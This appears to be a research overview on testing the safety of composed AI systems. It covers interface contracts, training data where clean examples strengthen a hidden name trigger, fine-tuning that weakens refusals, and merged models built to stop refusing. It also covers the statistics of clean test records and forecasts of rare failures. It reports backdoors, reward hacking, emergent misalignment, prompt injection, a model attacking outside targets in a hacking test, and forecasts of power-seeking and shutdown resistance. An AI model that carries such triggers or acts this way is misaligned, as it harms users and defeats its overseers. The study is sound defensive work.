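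The components of a system may also belong to different companies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. The result is a formal report about the employee that began with a passing remark, though each component did roughly what its makers intended. The company that runs the database may never see the classifier, and the classifier's provider may never see the report. Because the case is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

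Longer chains give a harmful combination more chances to occur. If there are $N$ possible chains and each has a probability $r$ of causing harm, Xie and colleagues approximate the probability of at least one harmful chain as

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

Ten skills can form 720 ordered chains of three. If each chain had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing harm, the formula would give about a 51% chance that at least one does. The formula treats the chains as independent, but chains that share a skill will often fail together. For the same average risk, this makes the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives. Xie and colleagues present the formula only as a way of accounting for risk, and they did not measure chains of three.

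### When are tests of the parts enough?

Testing components separately is enough if each of Spera's minimal unsafe sets present in a system lies within a single component. An unsafe system must then contain a component that is unsafe by itself, and a complete test of that component will find the problem. Otherwise, developers have to control what passes between components, keep dangerous capabilities apart, or check the whole set.

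#### Assumptions and guarantees at each interface

An interface contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Suppose a file reader guarantees that it marks every private document ($G_1$), provided that the computer's access settings are correct ($A_1$). A mail tool guarantees that no private document leaves the company ($G_2$), provided that every private document arrives with a mark ($A_2$). Then

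$$A_1\Rightarrow G_1,\qquad G_1\Rightarrow A_2,\qquad A_2\Rightarrow G_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A_1\Rightarrow G_2.$$

A developer can test each tool separately and then check that the file reader's guarantee covers the mail tool's assumption.

The argument can become circular if the access settings depend on messages from the mail tool, because $A_1$ may then depend on $G_2$. Both guarantees could fail together without either tool breaking its own contract. Even without this feedback, the example has a gap, because a language model that connects the two tools might summarise a private document, and the summary would be new text without a mark. The model needs a contract too, and its behaviour is much harder to guarantee than a simple tool's.

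Some guarantees provably hold when idealised systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved if there is no feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property, restrictiveness, that secure systems keep when connected. McLean shows that connection also preserves separability, which roughly requires secret and public activity to be independent.

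However, Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) point out in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems* that such properties can demand too much of each component. Complete independence, for instance, would stop an agent with private data from acting on a public web page, which may be the reason for having the agent. Their paper proposes contracts that take account of how the components connect. Weaker properties are easier to enforce but may not hold when components are combined. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, found that the security condition enforced by several practical programming tools can fail when two systems that satisfy it run side by side.

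Contracts also help only if they state the assumptions that matter. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by pointing to its successful use in a military tanker. That record was evidence about the subsystem only under the tanker's conditions. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and two fatal crashes followed.

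*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes machine-readable contracts for AI components. Each contract records a claim, the measurement behind it, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. When developers combine components, a set of rules calculates what follows from their contracts. In a case study, a prototype automatically blocked systems that broke a safety policy.

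This shows that software can apply the rules, but the rules also have to be right. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. If those scores are robust accuracies, the rule is not conservative. The first model fails on 20% of inputs and the second on 40%. If these are different inputs, both models are right on only 40%, and an attacker can make them disagree on the rest. The guaranteed score for the pair is therefore 0.4 unless the system has a reliable way to settle ties.

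#### Separated permissions

Developers can also keep capabilities apart when combining them would be dangerous. They could run a file-reading skill and a network skill in separate sessions, or require the user's approval before data passes from one to the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that isolation may work better than detection, but they did not measure its effect.

They also mention a scheme that attaches permissions to data. Each tool in a chain can remove permissions but never add them. If a private report carries permission to read and summarise but not to send, no tool in the chain can send the summary either, which closes the gap in the file reader's contract.

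Militaries have used a similar approach in computing for decades, and *Multilevel Security* describes it as surprisingly expensive. Programmers had to rewrite or greatly modify many applications, and administrators needed special training, so many organisations installed such systems without using their security features. Each new file received the highest classification of anything that might have gone into it, and some components accumulated so many labels that no single user could open their data. After reading one private document, an agent under a comparable scheme might be unable to send anything for the rest of the session.

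Separation also blocks useful work, such as searching all of an agency's top secret files, so people look for ways around it. British ministers held cabinet meetings on Zoom during the coronavirus crisis because they could not take the government's secure terminals home.

Even strict separation may leave small leaks. Two programs that share a processor can communicate if one varies its speed and the other measures it. According to *Multilevel Security*, the lowest rate to which developers have consistently limited such channels in ordinary operating systems is about one bit per second. That is too slow to steal satellite photographs, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes. Most government systems now hold data at a single classification level and rely on separate networks.

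#### Checks on the installed set

The least demanding of these measures is to apply the policy to the whole set of skills whenever the user installs a new one. Wang and colleagues propose a check that combines the capabilities of all installed skills and looks for any forbidden combination that the new skill completes. It blocks the installation if the combination is critical and gives a warning if it is not. On their collection of 1,520 skills, the check took less than a thousandth of a second per installation. It also catches combinations that need three skills, which checking only pairs would miss.

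False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. Judging by the audit, they would make up about four in five matches. The check treats access to credentials together with network access as critical, but only 5 of the 20 such matches in the sample were real risks, so most of the installations it blocked for that reason would probably have been harmless. Users who see many false warnings may start to accept them all. The check also reports only combinations that are new to the installed set. After a user accepts a warning about file reading and network access, another skill that opens a second route of the same kind raises no new warning, although a separate report does list risky pairs.

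The check is complete only for the ten combinations on its list, and only if the capability labels are correct. On a sample of 50 skills, the text patterns and a language model agreed only slightly more often than chance about which skills could read files. Spera's method repeatedly adds whatever the current capabilities make possible, so it can also follow chains in which one capability leads to another. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list, but somebody still has to write every rule.

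Whoever runs the check must also be able to see the whole system, and Neumann and Singh argue that this is seldom possible when several companies supply the parts. A list of capabilities records only what each component can do, so it would not show a fault inside the model itself. Training data and adapters that look safe separately can also combine to cause such a fault.

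## Can training data and model parts that look safe separately produce an unsafe model?

Developers often screen training data one example at a time and remove any that a filter or a reader flags as harmful. But what a model learns from one example depends on the others. Suppose a training set contains only red squares, all labeled "yes". A model can fit it by answering "yes" to anything red or to anything square. If somebody adds red circles labeled "no", only the rule about squares still fits. Adding the circles therefore changes what the model learns from the squares.

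A safety screen can also miss harm that comes from the training examples themselves. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Poisoned data are training examples that give a model a behaviour its developer does not want. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean examples made the poisoned data work, although clean examples would normally be expected to weaken the poison or at least do no harm.

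In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. This copy never answered in German. Next they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture replied in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The name had become a trigger, a feature of the input that switches on a hidden behaviour.

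Number lists can carry a preference for German. Earlier work had already found that a model can pick up traits from the outputs of another copy of itself, even if the outputs have no visible connection with the trait. In this case, whether the model picked up the preference depended on the clean lists.

Extra training does not explain the result. The 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German answers after as many training steps as the largest mixture, and 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. Removing the names from every example reduced the rate of German answers to zero in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried, as did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data but lack the name and the trait.

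With 30,000 examples in total each time, the rate was 0% when all the data was clean, 0% when all of it was poisoned, and 58.7% when 30% was poisoned. A second set of runs gave 36.7% for the 30% mixture, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This matches the example of Bob's bank access, where either change was safe without the other.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in other settings. The table shows what share of test inputs containing the trigger produced the unwanted behaviour.

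| Behaviour | Poisoned and clean examples | Poisoned only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 and 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 600 and 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 970 in total, 20% poisoned | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading digits as 7 | 500 and 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second row, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names and the clean ones were current names. The fourth row comes from a small image classifier, so the effect is not limited to language models.

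The third row matters most for safety, although the effect is the smallest. Its poisoned examples showed reward hacking, or satisfying a grading rule without doing the task properly, and each came with an instruction that asked for this behaviour. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, in the hope that a model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Under the instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers more than twice as often as the model trained on the poisoned examples alone. Under an ordinary prompt, it gave them 4.5% of the time, about as often as the untrained model. These figures come from the point in each run where misalignment under the instruction was highest, so they are close to a worst case.

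#### How the contrast could work

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model as an explanation. Let $u$ be how much of the trait the student model connects with the task (continuing number lists) and $v$ how much it connects with the trigger (the name). Poisoned examples contain both, so they push $u+v$ towards 1. Clean examples contain only the task and lack the trait, so they push $u$ towards 0. Training also penalises changes to the original model. This penalty acts like $a$ further examples without the trait that contain only the task, and $c$ that contain only the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of exactly the same kind, the student minimises

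$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2,$$

which gives

$$v=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}.$$

The task fills most of the prompt and the trigger is a single name, so a small change in how the model treats the task is enough to fit the poisoned data. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $u=0.96$ and $v=0.03$. The student associates the trait with number lists, and a tester who chats with it about other things doesn't see it. Adding 100,000 clean examples lowers $u$ to 0.01 and raises $v$ to 0.76, so the trait appears whenever somebody mentions Michael.

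The formula reproduces the rise and fall in the experiments, but it cannot be the whole explanation. It implies that $v$ stays below about 0.03 without clean data, however many poisoned examples there are. But a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answered Michael in German every time after training on 200,000 poisoned lists alone. The formula also does not include the training algorithm, even though the same model never learned the trait when trained with a simpler one.

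Both language models were small, with about 8 billion and 4 billion weights, and nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of larger models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models were more susceptible to poisoned data. That is a reason not to dismiss results from small models, but the study did not test whether clean data makes poisoned data more harmful.

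### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody has planted harmful data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on widely used collections of harmless instructions weakened models' refusals. In 2024, a team led by Luxi He reported that a small part of the data causes most of this effect. When the team fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples selected for their effect on it, the attack success rate rose to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples included an unusually high number of lists and maths questions, which contain nothing for a content filter to flag.

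More recent work therefore looks at what an example does to the model. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compute each example's gradient $g(z)$, which describes how training on example $z$ would change the weights. They then compare it with the gradients of $m$ known unsafe answers $t_1,\dots,t_m$:

$$\text{score}(z)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(z)\cdot g(t_j).$$

Reddy and colleagues scored about 939,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. A high score means that training on the example changes the model in roughly the same direction as training on unsafe answers would. They removed the top-scoring 20%, and models trained on the rest had attack success rates up to 22% lower. This worked better than removing examples that a language model judged unsafe. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems told as stories.

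They also tested the score on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. An insecure program scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another (chance is 50%). *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that the examples that cause most misalignment differ between models, so a dataset cleaned for one model may still cause misalignment in another. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) started with conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, and removing those its forecasts flagged often reduced misalignment further.

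Even so, a gradient score on a fixed model is calculated for each example separately. The 5,000 poisoned number lists would receive the same scores with or without the 100,000 clean lists, though only the mixture taught the model to answer in German. Such a score may flag the poisoned lists in both cases or in neither, but it cannot distinguish the two training sets.

### Adapters and merged models

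An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. Users can download several, for coding or medical questions for example, and add them to one base model. Merging does the same with whole models. In the simplest version, with base weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and specialist models $\theta_i$,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

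where $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of each specialist's contribution.

Merging adapters adds their changes to the weights, but the effects of those changes on behaviour can interact, just as the effects of altered inputs can. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two layers that each multiply it by 1, and the model stops refusing if the result exceeds 2.1. One adapter raises the first multiplier to 1.5, and another raises the second to 1.5. Either adapter alone gives a result of 1.5, and adding their separate increases of 0.5 predicts 2.0 for the merged model. The actual result is $1.5\times1.5=2.25$, so the merged model stops refusing.

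Merged parts often interfere with each other in some way. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four adapters that had each passed an audit. The crudest merging method cut accuracy on school maths problems from 70.7% to 60.3% and on coding from 62.8% to 44.5%, though better methods avoided most of the loss in maths. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca et al., 2026) merged two versions of a very small model, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and the other to classify how harmful a request is. The merged models still refused 81–85% of jailbreaks, so a test of refusals alone would have missed that they classified at most 12.9% of requests correctly.

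However, merging does not generally destroy refusals. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairs of five specialist models, and without an attack, the merges based on Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful requests. In *BYOL* (2026), merging kept bias and toxicity close to the base model's levels, while the specialist models did worse before merging. Merging can even make an unsafe component safer. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) reports that adding a safety adapter to an unsafe one greatly reduced harmful output.

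#### Refusal tests and attacks on merged models

Most such studies give the model each request on a fixed list of harmful requests once. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also used an automated attack that searches for text that gets the model to stop refusing. The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers to the same 50 requests before and after they were merged with a maths skill.

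| Model | Fixed requests | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with maths | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmerged | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with maths | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, unmerged | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B with maths | 64% | 54% |

The merged Qwen and Llama models look about equally safe on fixed requests, but the attack works more than twice as often on Qwen. The unmerged rows are just as important, because they show that Qwen was already vulnerable. Gemma-2-9B is a more extreme case. After merging it gave harmful answers to 2% of fixed requests and 60% of requests in published jailbreak templates, but the templates had worked 64% of the time before the merge. These failures are therefore evidence against relying on fixed refusal tests, not evidence that safe parts became unsafe together. Only Mistral, whose safety training was weak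 to begin with, seemed to lose some safety through the maths merge. (Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement in the other two on fixed requests to the way their judges scored copyright cases.)

#### Parts designed to fail together

An attacker who prepares the parts can cause much larger failures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models so that their hidden changes would combine into an attack on the merged model's refusals. They report these rates of harmful answers:

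| Models | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, separately | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.0% and 1.9% | 25.0% and 21.9% |
| Originals, merged | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Altered, separately | 26.3% and 29.0% | 23.3% and 3.1% | 23.1% and 26.2% |
| Altered, merged | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

The second row rules out merging itself as the cause. Of the altered models, only the Mistral pair and one Llama 3 model were about as safe as the originals, although Li and colleagues describe them all that way. Anyone who compared the altered Llama 2 models with the originals would have noticed the difference in safety. The Mistral pair had lost about 15 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which might also have aroused suspicion. Li and colleagues chose the merge settings that produced the most harm where they had not fixed the settings in advance.

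*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) reports the same kind of failure with adapters that seemed harmless individually but removed refusals when combined. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden trigger that worked no better than chance in the separate models but almost every time in the merged one, across 12 datasets.

### Does testing the finished model catch the problem?

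Testing the finished model catches merges that lose their refusals outright. Li and colleagues' merged models gave harmful answers to a standard list of 520 requests, with no special wording, and so would fail a basic refusal test. Someone who merges two models has only one new model to test, but a registry that wants to certify adapters in advance would have to test every combination. The test also has to come after the last change, because a developer's results are weak evidence about a model that a customer has since fine-tuned, even on harmless data.

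Testing the finished model can also miss a hidden trigger. Clarke and colleagues' model answered in German only when the prompt mentioned Michael, so a tester who never used the name would see no German answers, however many questions they asked. Random questions seldom contain a rare trigger. In *From Purity to Peril*, even well-informed detectors found nothing wrong with the separate models, but this does not show that they would also miss the trigger after merging.

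Testers who know the training data are more likely to detect the misalignment. In the reward-hacking experiment, the trained model still gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time when the prompt resembled the inoculation instruction but didn't describe reward hacking, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that after three common treatments, emergent misalignment no longer appeared on the standard test but returned when prompts echoed the training data. Prompts modelled on the training data are therefore worth including in any test, but somebody who downloads only the weights may be unable to write them.

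Developers could also try to remove possible triggers before training. Clarke and colleagues suggest deleting or standardising features that reveal where data came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources, but they have not tested this as a defence. Removing the names did prevent the German answers, but in real data a developer may not know which feature acts as the trigger.

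## How much does a clean test record prove?

The model that answered in German only when a prompt mentioned Michael would have passed any number of tests that left out the name. Hidden triggers are an extreme case, but a clean record is also limited evidence about a system with ordinary, scattered faults, and a short calculation shows how limited.

Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails a single test. If the tests are independent, it passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives the largest value that remains:

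$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if people use the system a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but these tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean tests.

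The 95% means that if the failure rate were 0.1% or more, at least 95% of testers who ran 3,000 tests would have seen a failure. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%. A tester who wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger test. The company had GPT-6 Astra, released in September, redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks in a simulation. Its own staff had originally given these tasks to AI agents. An automated monitor for misbehaviour raised 34 flags (0.063%) for serious actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and none at the highest level, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate at the highest level is below about 1 in 18,000, which would still allow up to 55 cases in a million tasks.

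### What the rule takes for granted

Automation may make it practical to run three million tests, but it is harder to make them count as three million independent samples of real use. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 30 situations, each in 100 different wordings, and the system responds to all the wordings of a situation in the same way. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

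The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If a grading program detects only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. A developer who fixes failures and reruns the same 3,000 tests can't apply the rule to the second run, because the fixes were aimed at those tests.

Real use also changes. Suppose customers start using a system for a purpose the tests didn't cover, and that purpose grows to 5% of requests. The old tests still support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate for the other 95%, but the system might fail on every new request, so the limit for all requests rises to about 5.1%.

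Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a clean record can depend on the setting. OpenAI gave the model very difficult hacking exercises and planted services nearby that it was not supposed to attack. Astra never attacked them, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute also used difficult hacking exercises, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. There, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. A tester who ran only 100 tests would have a 67% chance of a clean record at the lower rate, and about a three-in-a-million chance at the higher one.

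The assumption about real use fails when there is an attacker, as with the sticker on the road sign, so the rule gives no upper limit on how often someone who knows about a fault can trigger it.

### Rare combinations

A system's behaviour may depend on many factors at once, such as the language of a request, its length, the tools available and the type of file. With 20 factors that can each take five values, there are

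$$5^{20}\approx95\text{ trillion}$$

combinations. A computer that ran a million tests a second would need about three years to try them all. A suite of 3,000 tests covers at most one combination in 32 billion.

This number overstates the difficulty, because few failures are likely to need particular values of all 20 factors. But even a failure that needs only a few conditions can be very rare. If each condition holds in 1% of uses, independently of the others, every extra condition makes the failure 100 times rarer.

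| Conditions needed together | Frequency in random tests | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.01 |

A suite of 3,000 random tests would almost certainly reveal a fault that needs one condition to occur. It has about a 26% chance of revealing one that needs two conditions, and a 0.3% chance of revealing one that needs three. At a million uses a day, users would encounter the three-condition fault about once a day.

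Multiplying the frequencies of several conditions gives the frequency of the combination only if the conditions are independent. Fog, darkness and a wet road often occur together. Suppose each occurs in one in 100 uses. If they were independent, all three would occur together once in a million uses. But if the second is present half the time the first is, and the third is present half the time the first two are, all three occur together once in 400 uses. Testers therefore can't work out how common the combination is from how common each condition is.

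Testers can find such faults faster if they set the factors themselves instead of imitating real use. If they choose each of the five values equally often, any particular combination of three values appears in one test in 125, and about 375 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. A covering array guarantees that every such combination appears. But the share of failures in tests chosen in these ways no longer estimates the share in use, so testers can't apply the rule of three to a clean result to set an upper limit on everyday failures.

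### Software and cars that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the limits of testing in aircraft control and other fields where a software failure can kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their 1990 work on the subject. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need about 342 years.

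Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing could not demonstrate reliability of this kind. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) also examined two ways around the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the history of faults found and fixed, but the paper showed that these models still need too much testing. The second was to combine separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. This requires the programs to fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment had called into question. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini) observed that critical requirements often exceed what engineers can build, and more often exceed what they can demonstrate.

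Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence, leads to a similar limit. Suppose an engineer begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the next $t$ hours will also be clean is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be clean. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 clean tests there is about a 0.3% chance that the next million uses will all be clean. An engineer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a mathematical proof about part of the design, could reasonably be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the tests.

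*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Many uses of AI can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours, and for those a large test can be quite informative.

#### How many test miles does a driverless car need?

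Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the argument to driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer needs

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. If the cars do have some fatal crashes, or the developer wants to prove a small improvement over human drivers, the distance increases steeply. Kalra and Paddock's requirements range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

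No developer was close to this in 2016. GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, warned in *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. Ten million miles without a death would not rule out a rate as high as 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate.

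Waymo has since gone far beyond these distances. It has published results on more than 100 million driverless miles, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. This is much stronger evidence than anyone had in 2016. That distance is enough to reveal a large difference in injury crashes but not in deaths, because human drivers at the 2016 rate would have only about one death over 100 million miles. Even a fleet that drove that far without a death would have little more than a third of the clean miles that Kalra and Paddock's minimum requires.

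The result doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's argument, which was about proving safety before release, because Waymo's cars drove these miles when they were already on public roads. If the software changed during that time, some of the miles are evidence about versions that have since been replaced.

### Average failures, repeated tries and the worst case

Suppose two systems each fail in 1% of attempts across 100 situations. System A has a 1% chance of failing on any attempt in any situation. System B always fails in one situation and never in the other 99. A tester who counts failures per attempt gets the same result for both. But if the tester tries each situation 15 times and counts the situations with at least one failure, A averages 14 such situations and B has one. With 100 tries per situation, A averages 63 and B still has one. But B's failure rate in its worst situation is 100%,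 compared with 1% for A.

An attacker who can easily retry would prefer A, because repeated attempts work in every situation, while one who gets only a single try would prefer B, provided they know which situation to use. No single percentage describes both dangers, and a clean record limits only the average failure rate. If a tester tries 3,000 random situations once each and sees no failure, the system could still fail every time in one out of every 1,000 situations.

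In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads while working. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of these attacks in the company's own tests. It also reports a test with Gray Swan, a security company, in which the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, averaged over the behaviours the attackers wanted. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed only 3.1% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong. But a reader who saw only the first figure might expect persistent attackers to succeed much less often than they did in the second test.

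### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording only a pass or a failure discards information. Duan and colleagues learned more from clean tests by recording how close a model came to an error. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly measure the probability that a query gets a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, $p_i$. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that is refused in one test might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester can estimate $p_i$ by sending the same query many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

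From these probabilities they define three measures of risk for $n$ queries:

$$\text{worst-query risk}=\max_i p_i,\qquad \text{behaviour frequency}=\Pr(p_i>\tau),\qquad \text{aggregate risk}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The first, worst-query risk, is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query. The second is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$, such as 50%. The third, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one failure if users send each query once. These measures can be very different. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

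#### Extending the tail

All three measures depend heavily on the few most dangerous queries, which a small test is unlikely to include. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the most dangerous queries that it did include. They first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the share $S(\psi)$ of queries above a high score follows

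$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is found by setting $S(\psi)=1/n$:

$$\psi_n\approx-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

This is a straight line when plotted against $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the probability that the most dangerous query works. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 works once in a million tries and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will work about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sent the original 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly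 have had a clean record.

#### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output instead of judging whole answers.

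The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The other forecasts could be far off, since the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

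The advantage was greater for behaviour frequency when no query in the small test had passed the threshold. The typical error was then a factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for keywords that would make them useful to an attacker. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the best query would succeed in more than half of its tries.

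They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without an attacker. They gave it 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and asked multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points for questions where no instructions in the small test had made the harmful answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does with real tools.

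#### What the forecasts cannot foresee

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it doesn't cover attackers who adjust their requests in response to the model's answers, or customers who find new uses for the model. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so a developer would have to extrapolate much further than Jones and colleagues could check.

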